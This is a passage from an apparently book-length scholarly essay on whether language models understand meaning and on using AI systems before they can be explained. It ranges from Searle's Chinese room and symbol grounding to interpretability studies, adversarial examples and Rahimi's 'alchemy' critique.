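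Wright underestimates how general Searle's argument is. Searle said that he could have any formal program he liked, which includes one with a map of meanings in it. The man in the room could look up the numbers for each symbol and calculate with them without ever learning that one list stands for apples. The camera would only send him more numbers, as it did in the robot. Wright is really offering a different account of understanding, in which to understand is to use information structures that do the same job as those behind understanding in the human brain. This is a form of functionalism, so he is rejecting Searle's axiom about syntax, as functionalists did in 1980. Those functionalists could only suppose that a program might have such structures, whereas Wright can point to trained models. Researchers can look inside these models to see how closely their structures resemble those in the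 brain.

People on both sides of the debate still use the Chinese room. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes how people who believe that language models have passed Turing's test disagree about what this shows. Some take it as a sign of intelligence, and others deny that it is one, for Searle's reason. Rapaport has long argued that understanding is itself a kind of syntax, in which a system links words to internal representations of concepts. By 2015 Schank, whose programs Searle had attacked, had come to believe that no computer understands what you tell it.

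Chatbots' statements about themselves don't show whether they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first said it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Either answer may reflect its training text, and its developers shape how it talks about itself.

### How much depends on consciousness

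Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality. It mentions consciousness only in passing, when Searle allows that some other chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it", and he doesn't use it as a premise. Wright is therefore almost right to say that the paper never mentions consciousness. By 2010 Searle was saying the Chinese room had shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". He connected the two in his later work, where he held that a mental state can be about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious.

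Terry Horgan defended this version of the argument in 2013. He thought the real lesson of the Chinese room was that genuine intentionality requires states with a felt character, which are about things because of how they feel. On this view, Searle has a much better answer to the systems reply. Anyone who says that the man and his books together understand Chinese must accept that they share, or could share, a conscious experience, which is far harder to believe than that they store and use information about hamburgers. A causal connection between the robot's symbols and hamburgers would not be enough either, unless the robot could be conscious.

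But the room does not establish the connection between understanding and consciousness. When the man handles the symbol for "hamburger", he doesn't know what it stands for, and he doesn't have the experience of understanding it. The example can't show which of these matters, because he lacks both. Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that semantics cannot come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of semantics cannot come from syntax.

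There are reasons to separate understanding from conscious experience. We say that toddlers and dogs understand some words even when we don't know what they experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary person who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers 12, but whose conscious experience is of a question about 10 and 14. If this person always responds correctly to what others say, it seems odd to deny that they understood the question because their experience was wrong. A defender of Searle could reply that this person at least has experiences, and that a being with none would be different.

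Anyone who accepts Searle's connection between understanding and consciousness can deny that a chatbot understands, even while admitting that it uses words correctly, grasps how things depend on one another and has internal states that track the world, because none of this shows that it is conscious. Without that connection, the denial needs another reason, such as a missing link between the chatbot's words and the things they stand for.

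## Whether meaning and structured thought can be learned from examples, 1988 to 2026

Searle intended his Chinese room argument to apply to every program, however it was produced. Over the next ten years, other critics raised narrower objections about what a system can learn from examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain the structure of thought, and Harnad doubted that anything could learn meanings from symbols alone.

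Critics had reason to attack neural networks again because researchers had largely solved the training problem that had held back the perceptron. Their method, called backpropagation, became widely known in 1986. It uses units whose output changes smoothly, so a program can calculate how much each connection, even in the early layers, contributed to an error. Researchers who modelled the mind with such networks called themselves connectionists.

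### John loves the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised an enormous phrase book might have learned "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called real speakers' ability *systematicity*, and argued that thought has it too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. They were prepared to bet that the same is true of most animals, because it would be strange if you could teach an animal to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one in which a triangle is larger than a square.

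Their explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. This requires mental symbols that combine by rules, a "language of thought", and mental processes that respond to how the symbols are arranged. A conventional computer can work this way. If it has a rule for deriving P from any expression of the form "P and Q", it can derive "A" from "A and B", and "C" from "C and D". A simple network might have one unit labelled "A and B" with a connection to another labelled "A". The first unit has no parts corresponding to the "A" and "B" in its label. The connection gives the network no tendency to infer "C" from "C and D", so it could learn one inference without the other.

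Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that one could build a symbol-processing computer out of network units, as one can out of transistors, so they did not claim that networks are incapable of systematic thought. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have described how the symbolic theory might be implemented rather than offered an alternative to it.

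This argument was about how to explain human minds, but it also bears on whether a network can have structured thoughts at all. The second half of the dilemma implies that a network would have them if it learned from examples to process symbols, even if that didn't support connectionism as a theory of psychology.

### Smolensky's vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked what a network can do when it spreads a representation over many units. The activity of many units is a list of numbers, or vector. Simply adding the vectors for the words in a sentence would lose their order. If "John" is (1, 2) and "the girl" is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Smolensky therefore gave each position in the sentence, or *role*, a vector of its own, and combined it with the vector of the word that fills it. The combination, called a tensor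 product, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The whole sentence is the sum of these products:

sentence = Σ filler<sub>i</sub> ⊗ role<sub>i</sub>

Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb to keep the lists short:

| What the numbers encode | Numbers |
|---|---|
| John as subject | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| The girl as object | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
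| Sum, for "John loves the girl" | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| The girl as subject | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| John as object | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum, for "The girl loves John" | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different vectors, and a network can use simple arithmetic to recover which person has which role. To find the subject of the first sentence, it averages the first two numbers, which gives 1, and the last two, which gives 2. The result, (1, 2), is the vector for John. No single number in 4, −2, 3, 1 stands for John, because both people contribute to every number.

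Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, took Smolensky to be saying that the vectors encode the tree structures of the classical theory. In the classical theory, writing down "John loves the girl" involves writing down "John", which can then have effects of its own. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that if "John" is not actually present in the vector, it can't cause anything and so can't explain anything. They also objected that a network can be trained to accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John", so any systematicity in a network would be a lucky accident, whereas in people it is the rule.

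The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes two answers to the argument. Chalmers objected that it proves too much, because it would apply to every network, including one that implements a symbol system, and the brain is a network. Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out that a programmer can also write a symbolic program that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Neither kind of machine guarantees systematicity without further assumptions about how it works. I think this second answer is right, and it changes the question from one about architecture to one about what training produces.

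### What networks do with new combinations

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, to translate commands in an artificial language, such as "jump twice" and "walk around left", into sequences of actions. When trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested on the rest, the best networks got over 99 per cent right. Lake and Baroni then ran a harder test to see whether the networks could use a familiar verb in new combinations. "Jump" appeared in training only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every kind of command. A person who has learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" knows what "jump twice" means, but the best network got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. Networks trained on short action sequences also did badly on commands that required longer ones, getting at most about 21 per cent right.

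These networks behaved much as if they had memorised phrases without learning how to combine the words in them. The first test could not have shown this, because the networks were trained on a random selection of commands, which included some very similar to nearly all the others.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results with a different kind of training. They first taught 25 people a miniature language in which nonsense words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" is a red circle and "dax fep" is three red circles, then "fep" means "three times", and "zup fep" should be three of whatever "zup" is. After 14 examples, people followed new instructions correctly about 81 per cent of the time. Some of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as treating "fep" as the name of another circle.

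Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer on a long series of such languages, each with its own word meanings, so the network could not rely on memorising any one language and had to work out the meanings from a few examples each time. It got about 82 per cent right on the same test as the people, and made similar mistakes. But it still failed on answers longer than any in its training. Millière and Buckner report further criticisms that the network could fail on small variations of structures it had learned, that its success depended on arbitrary features such as which label went with which meaning, and that it could not extend an operation to more repetitions. The critics concluded that it had learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching rather than real rules.

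How damaging this is depends on the standard of comparison. People did not score 100 per cent on the test, as a symbolic program with the right rules would have. The network is a fairly good model of what people did in that experiment, but a poor one of someone who, having understood "three times", can go on to "nine times".

Other tests distinguish between putting a known word into a familiar structure and building a structure that never occurred in training. Standard transformers are nearly perfect at the first task in artificial languages. They initially failed almost completely at the second, for example when a phrase like "on the table" modified only objects in training but had to modify a subject in the test. Millière and Buckner cite later work that traced part of this failure to quirks in the notation used for the benchmark's answers. Transformers improved considerably after researchers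 changed the notation without changing the meaning.

### How transformers keep track of who loves what

Language models learn from far more varied text. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) observe that, on the classical view, networks should fail catastrophically at producing complex English sentences, but language models produce them almost flawlessly. Good output alone doesn't show how the models do this, so researchers have studied their internal workings.

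A model that reads "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" has to connect each person with the right food, which psychologists call *binding*. Some researchers found that models tag a name and its attribute as a pair by adding the same kind of vector to the internal vectors of both. Others thought that models mainly use position. Asked who loves pie, a model would locate "pie" in the second clause and then retrieve the name from that clause, Ann.

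Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position is only part of the answer. They gave a model this text and asked what Tim loves:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea.

Then they took the model's internal activity from a second run and transplanted it into the first. In the second run, the text was different and the question was about Ann:

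- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea.

The model should answer "jam" if the transplanted activity meant "second clause", "ale" if it meant "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it pointed directly at the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms across nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. With 20 groups of items in the list, the position mechanism worked well at the beginning and end, but in one model it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers about the middle. The other two mechanisms partly made up for this. A formula combining all three matched the models' next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

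The models can bind the items in each pair, even when they can't have memorised the pair. They use several overlapping methods, and the one based on position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. A classical computer would store each pair at an address and read it back equally well from anywhere in the list.

There is also direct evidence for Smolensky's proposal. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a team that includes Smolensky, tried to replace a network's internal vectors with vectors calculated from the tensor product formula:

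vector = W(Σ filler<sub>i</sub> ⊗ role<sub>i</sub>) + b

W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network. The team fitted the formula to each network's vectors, replaced those vectors with the calculated ones, and checked whether the output changed. The output changed little or not at all, both in small networks trained on lists and in seven language models. The team studied one of these language models in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and English.

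McCoy and colleagues also edited the vectors. After a model was given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to object adjective. The model then continued as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is a good answer to Fodor's complaint that the parts in Smolensky's vectors can't cause anything, since changing one part had the effect one would expect.

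Fodor and Pylyshyn had also suggested in 1988 that a network might have one feature for John as the one who loves and a separate, unrelated feature for John as the one who is loved, which would leave systematicity unexplained. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by fitting their formula without any sentence in which "scientist" was the subject. The formula still worked for such sentences, so the model's code for the word in that position follows from its codes for the word and the position. The language model's training text no doubt included many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, so this result concerns how the model stores combinations and doesn't show that it could handle a word that had never appeared as a subject in its training.

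These findings fit the second half of the 1988 dilemma quite well, since networks that handle structure seem to do so by approximating symbols in roles. But nobody designed the symbols into them. Training on examples produced them in several kinds of network, so "lucky accident" is a poor description. Fodor and Pylyshyn may still be right that thought needs structured symbols, but people who concluded from their argument that networks could not learn such symbols were wrong.

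### The Chinese dictionary and the octopus

Handling structure perfectly would still not give a system the meanings of "John" or "pie". In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad illustrated this with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one meaningless string and find only more of them, without end. Learning it might just be possible, since people do decipher ancient scripts, but they do so by relying on their knowledge of another language and the world it describes. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language this way was impossible, and that any system that has only symbols is in the same position.

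His solution was to connect some words to the senses. To tell one horse from another, a system would need internal copies of what reaches its senses. To name horses, it would also need detectors for the features that distinguish them from everything else. He suggested that neural networks could learn these detectors. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. On this account, most words can get their meaning from other words, as long as enough words are connected to the senses.

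Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation.

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for B's opinion, the octopus can say that it is a great idea without being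 found out. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has nothing useful to say. They sent a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were no help either.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas the models' training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and what people did with them. The story has not held up well as a prediction that systems trained on text would fail in emergencies. But Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning follows from their definition and from the claim that text contains only form, and good advice about bears does not refute either.

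In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this view its slogan, "stochastic parrot", in their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was mostly about problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and the unexamined prejudices in their training text. It used the phrase to describe a language model as a system that strings words together according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. They argued that the text seems coherent because readers cannot help looking for a mind behind it.

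The psychologist Gary Lupyan considers it an insult to people's intelligence to call language models parrots. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are really unable to tell competent language from parroting. He adds that his five-year-old uses language very well without being able to diagram a sentence, and that use is what counts. Lupyan makes a strong case that models can use words correctly, but Bender and Koller could accept all of it, because they asked whether the words are about anything for the model.

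### Four ways the words might have meaning

The replies to Bender and Koller rely on different theories of what gives words their meaning, and none of these theories has general agreement.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's output can refer to things because people's words do. They draw on Saul Kripke's account of names. Many people's only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Dedekind in fact discovered. When they say "Peano" they still mean Peano, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. If people can refer to someone they know little about and are mistaken about, a model with no direct contact with the people it names might do so too, provided that it counts as a member of the language community.

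The usual objection is that Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe two answers. Steffen Koch suggests that the model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough. If Pepp is right, reference is easy to achieve and is very little evidence of understanding, since a person who has only overheard the name "Peano" can refer to him while understanding hardly anything about him.

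Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think that a word's meaning is its role among other concepts, not the thing it refers to. "Justice" is meaningful although there is nothing to point at, and so is "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists. Text is full of evidence about these roles because people used the concepts when they wrote it, so a model could learn them from text alone.

This assumes that meaning is conceptual role and that patterns of prediction amount to such a role, and both assumptions are open to doubt. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, changing one belief changes the meaning of every word slightly. It is also hard to see how roles alone settle what would make a sentence true. Searle's man could read the same symbols as chess moves or as stock market predictions, and a network of relations between words might likewise fit more than one set of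 things. Block, who developed the theory of conceptual roles, counted links to perception and action as part of a role, and a model trained only on text has no obvious equivalent of those links.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to function, drawing on a theory of how an internal state can be wrong. Flies, and occasionally bees, set off a certain state in a frog. On this theory, the state is about flies because natural selection preserved it for helping frogs catch them, so the state is in error when a bee sets it off. If it were about whatever set it off, it could never be wrong. Training a language model also preserves some states and removes others. Predicting the next word would mostly select for states that track words. In later training, people reward answers for being true or helpful, and a state that survives because it helps the model get facts about the world right could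 acquire the function of tracking those facts. They think prediction alone might sometimes give states this function too, in limited areas.

An opponent can question what the later training selects for. People reward answers that look right to them, so a state might survive because it tracks the raters' opinions rather than the facts. These two functions are hard to tell apart when the raters know the facts, but when they don't, the state's function may be to please them. The reply also depends on the theory of function, which someone who thinks meaning requires conscious experience will not accept.

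Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make the most modest claim. Their view, *bibliotechnism*, is that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or printing press. Its output gets its meaning only from the text it came from, just as a photocopied letter gets its meaning from the original. The main difficulty, which they raise themselves, is that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters, make up names for the picture's parts, and go on using those names correctly. No earlier text gave those names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald answer that if treating the model as having beliefs and intentions is the best way to explain its behaviour, then it has them and can introduce new names. This solves the problem but weakens the comparison with a library, which has no intentions.

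The four replies support different conclusions about understanding. The replies based on inherited reference and derivative meaning show at most that the output has meaning before a reader interprets it. Conceptual roles and functions would give the system meanings of its own, which Harnad asked for and Searle said it lacked.

### When the training is no longer text alone

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked language technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who took part, 51 per cent agreed. For a model that also had access to images, sensors and the means to act, 67 per cent agreed. The survey did not define "some non-trivial sense", so some respondents may have disagreed only about what "understand" means. But access to more than text apparently changed the answer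 for about a sixth of the group.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that many of the most powerful models process images, audio or video by turning them into tokens alongside the text. A network that learns to connect "zebra" with pictures of zebras has something like the link Harnad proposed, learned in the way he suggested. Searle would object, as he did to the robot reply, that a camera only supplies more symbols. Harnad would not object, because he thought the causal link between an object, its effect on the senses and the resulting internal state was the right sort of connection.

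Tools provide another connection. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets information that nobody wrote down for it, since the message depends on what the program did. Developers also use such results in training by rewarding a model for code that passes its tests. Human ratings are less direct feedback and have the weakness already described.

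Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only on form, so it doesn't apply as it stands to these models. It may still apply in part, because most of what they learn comes from text. Keller and Eisenmann report a case in which the lack of sight seems to matter. In a variation on a standard psychological test, someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 tended to predict that the person would believe the label, though anyone who has seen a clear plastic bag knows that the popcorn would be visible. Later work found that models made fewer such mistakes when the text explained what it means for a bag to be transparent, and a sentence was often enough.

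Mollo and Millière conclude from their theory that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A camera adds a causal link to the world, but an internal state is about what the camera shows only if the state has the function of tracking it. On their theory, a system without a camera could also have states with the function of tracking the world, if its training selected for them. Harnad would reject this last claim, because he holds that the chain of definitions has to end in the senses.

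### "It only predicts the next word"

An objective determines which systems survive selection or training, but we can infer little from it about the methods those systems use. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people also do mathematics. People often overlook this when they try to settle all these questions by pointing out that a language model only predicts words, an error Millière and Buckner identified as the redescription fallacy. Keller and Eisenmann likewise argue that people who draw conclusions from the simplicity of the objective misunderstand optimisation.

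Subject-verb agreement is one test of whether a model can learn grammar from examples. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model can predict the verb well by working out which noun is the subject. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text in which the subject was right beside its verb. The models still chose the correct form when many words separated the two, so training to predict words had taught them a rule that went beyond their examples.

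Sceptics can reasonably argue that a model's training text explains a particular success, as when a model that has read thousands of chess games produces plausible moves. Language models don't look up stored replies as Block's imagined machine does, but they might still succeed mainly on cases that resemble their training examples and fail on those that don't. Lake and Baroni's networks did this in 2018, and experiments can test whether other trained models do too.

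One can also legitimately argue from how a system is built, if one specifies which ability the design rules out and why. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer of a given size cannot solve certain problems in a single pass, whatever its training. Bender and Koller's argument has this form too. They said that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, and that text does not contain this relation. They did not rule out an ability just because the model was trained to predict words. To answer them, one has to show that text carries enough of that relation, or that meaning is something else.

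## Using systems before anyone can explain them, 1950 to 2026

Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot's words mean anything to it can both use it to write a program, because they only need the program to work. Many people go further and claim that it is reasonable to use a capability before anyone understands where it comes from. Historical examples can show that people do this, but whether they should is harder to settle.

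Turing expected people to use machines before anyone could explain them. When he described the imitation game in 1950, he wanted to allow for a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked, because they had used a largely experimental method. At the end of the paper, he estimated that writing a program good enough for the game might take sixty people fifty years, so he suggested writing a simpler "child" program and educating it. He warned that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, whereas programmers in ordinary computing try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing added that learned processes never give completely certain results.

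A remark in The New Yorker of 6 December 1958 sounds similar but makes a different point from Turing's. The magazine's writers had met Rosenblatt for an article called "Rival" and asked him what practical use the perceptron would be. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, reprint a line from the article in a poem: "In these matters, you know, use follows invention." The poem does not name the speaker, who is presumably Rosenblatt. He seems to have meant that people find uses for a machine once it exists. That need not involve any lack of understanding, since an inventor can understand a machine perfectly and have no use for it.

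### Steam, ether and aspirin

Defenders of unexplained systems usually point to older inventions that worked long before anyone had a theory of them.

| Invention | Early use | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, 1712 | Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824; the laws of thermodynamics, around 1850 |
| Anaesthesia | William Morton's public demonstration of ether, 1846 | Still incomplete |
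| Aspirin | Made at Bayer in 1897 | John Vane's discovery of its main effect on the body's chemistry, 1971; further detail in 1995 |

The dates support the historical claim, but the steam engine is a poor match for a neural network. Newcomen could have told you what every part of his engine was for. He lacked a general theory of how much work anyone can get out of heat. When that theory came, it said that an engine working between a hot temperature T<sub>h</sub> and a cold one T<sub>c</sub>, measured from absolute zero, can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

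1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>

No heat engine working between 100 °C and 20 °C can be more than about 21 per cent efficient. This limit applies even to engines that nobody has built, so a record of successful use can't establish it.

Drugs are a closer match, because doctors can know that one works and have little idea why. The official leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, has stated that its mechanism is unknown. But decades of apparently successful use can fail to reveal a danger. Doctors had given aspirin to feverish children for about eighty years before studies in the early 1980s linked it with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Vane's explanation of how aspirin works, then about ten years old, had not revealed the danger either. Researchers found it by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who did not.

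Anaesthesia was dangerous from the start. In 1848 Hannah Greener, who was fifteen, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform for an operation on her toenail. Surgeons kept using anaesthetics because operating without them was terrible, and they became much safer largely because someone watches each patient throughout and can change the dose. These precedents show that using something before anyone can explain it can be worthwhile when the drug stays the same from one year to the next and someone is in the room to notice problems.

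### Networks that could memorise anything

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, made it hard to ignore that people were using systems they could not explain. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with about 60 million weights in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Companies soon adopted such networks, though nobody could explain in detail how they distinguished a cat from a dog.

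A year later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. To make one, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, then adjusts the pixels to change that answer. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the network's weights.

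Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight with an average size of 0.01. If the attacker moves every pixel by just 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum changes by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

A change of 1 per cent in any one pixel is too small to notice, but the changes to all the pixels shift the classification in the same direction. Students at MIT later altered a photograph of a cat so that Google's system classified it as guacamole, and painted a model turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle.

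It was also unclear why the networks succeeded on ordinary pictures. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one, so that one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. A network could then learn the labels only by memorising them. One network still matched the random labels on 100 per cent of the training pictures, but it scored 9.78 per cent on new pictures, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again scored 100 per cent on the training pictures, but 85.75 per cent on new ones.

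Other networks came very close to fitting the random labels perfectly. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. The networks learned the labels even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each example. The 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR10 have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, so about 103,000 weights would be enough, but the network in the experiment had 1.6 million.

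This was a problem for the standard theory of why learning from examples works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set that theory out for philosophers. Call the share of training examples that a model gets wrong L<sub>S</sub>, and the probability that it gets a new example wrong L<sub>D</sub>. The theory assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. It then proves that, with high probability,

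L<sub>D</sub> ≤ L<sub>S</sub> + ε

The term ε shrinks as the number of examples grows, and rises with the *capacity* of the class of models, which is roughly its ability to fit any set of labels. The class of straight lines has low capacity. If a straight line separates thousands of good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a straight line can fit so few of the possible labellings.

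A network that fits random labels has a capacity so high that ε is close to 1, and the theorem then guarantees only that the error is at most about 100 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't explain anything about these networks. The network and the training method can't explain the results on their own either, because both were the same in the two runs and the results were completely different. When Zhang and colleagues also turned off the usual devices for discouraging memorisation, accuracy on new pictures fell somewhat but stayed far above chance.

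Ten years later, researchers still disagree about how much of this is mysterious. Many think that training tends to pick a simple model from all those that fit the examples perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the old theory proved a connection between simple *classes* of models and success on new cases, whereas nobody has proved one for the properties that the new accounts call "simple" in an individual model. In their view, the word hides the assumption that such a connection exists. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that much of the behaviour also occurs in simple linear models, and that decades-old formal frameworks can explain it. A learning method that mildly prefers simpler solutions does not have to forbid complicated ones. This makes the good results of huge networks less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the preference suits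 photographs or English.

Testing the networks on new pictures correctly showed that one had learned something and the other had not, so these results gave no reason to doubt testing. But researchers had no way to tell beforehand, from the design, which result they would get.

### Alchemy and debt

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years before. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers were collecting tricks that worked without knowing why they worked. Dreyfus had also compared artificial intelligence to alchemy in 1965, but to argue that it would never reach its goal.

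Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* (2017), he argued that inventions almost always come before the theory of them, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He compared criticising engineers for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who later developed the theory of heat engines. He also thought such criticism was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge. He compared their preference for methods they could prove things about to looking for lost car keys under the street light after dropping them somewhere else.

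In some of LeCun's examples, the theory came first. Maxwell's theory predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone built an electronic one. But LeCun's example from his own field is strong, because a rule forbidding methods without a theory would have prevented most of what deep learning has achieved.

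Rahimi and Recht had not proposed such a rule. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) they explained that "alchemy" meant a method that gets practical results, and that they wanted researchers to put more effort into justifying their methods, not to invent less. They meant rigour in the sense of better experiments more than mathematics. They thought researchers too often tried things until a benchmark score improved, when simple controlled experiments could have shown what caused the improvement. They also worried that just changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers can lead training to a very different result. They acknowledged that another of their examples had turned out to be an ordinary software bug.

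*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares deep learning with cryptography before it had a theory. This is less comforting than the comparison with the steam engine. People trusted the Vigenère cipher for centuries and called it indecipherable, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method of breaking it in 1863. A cipher's users may see no sign of weakness because the people who look for one don't report what they find, and users of deep learning may be unaware of adversarial examples for the same reason.

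Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described the general problem in *Intellectual Debt*, a version of which appeared in The New Yorker in July 2019. We incur intellectual debt when we use an answer and put off finding out why it is right, and good results remove the pressure to find out. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019) quotes him as saying that critics had rightly looked at how AI can go wrong, but that we should also worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right".

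Zittrain did not think all such debt was bad. Nobody needs a theory of why a strange pizza recipe tastes good. He was more worried about the debt building up in places where systems meet and nobody is keeping track. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon set the price of the same book about flies by formula. One charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first one's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

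0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a book that starts at 100 dollars passes 1.7 million dollars after 41 rounds, and the real book did reach that price. Two simple rules that anyone could read had produced it. Zittrain expected thousands of interacting systems that nobody could explain to be much less predictable. He wanted people to keep a record of where they had used unexplained answers, so that researchers would know which ones to investigate first.

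### The pneumonia model

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows that a model can do well in tests and still be dangerous. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a traditional method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

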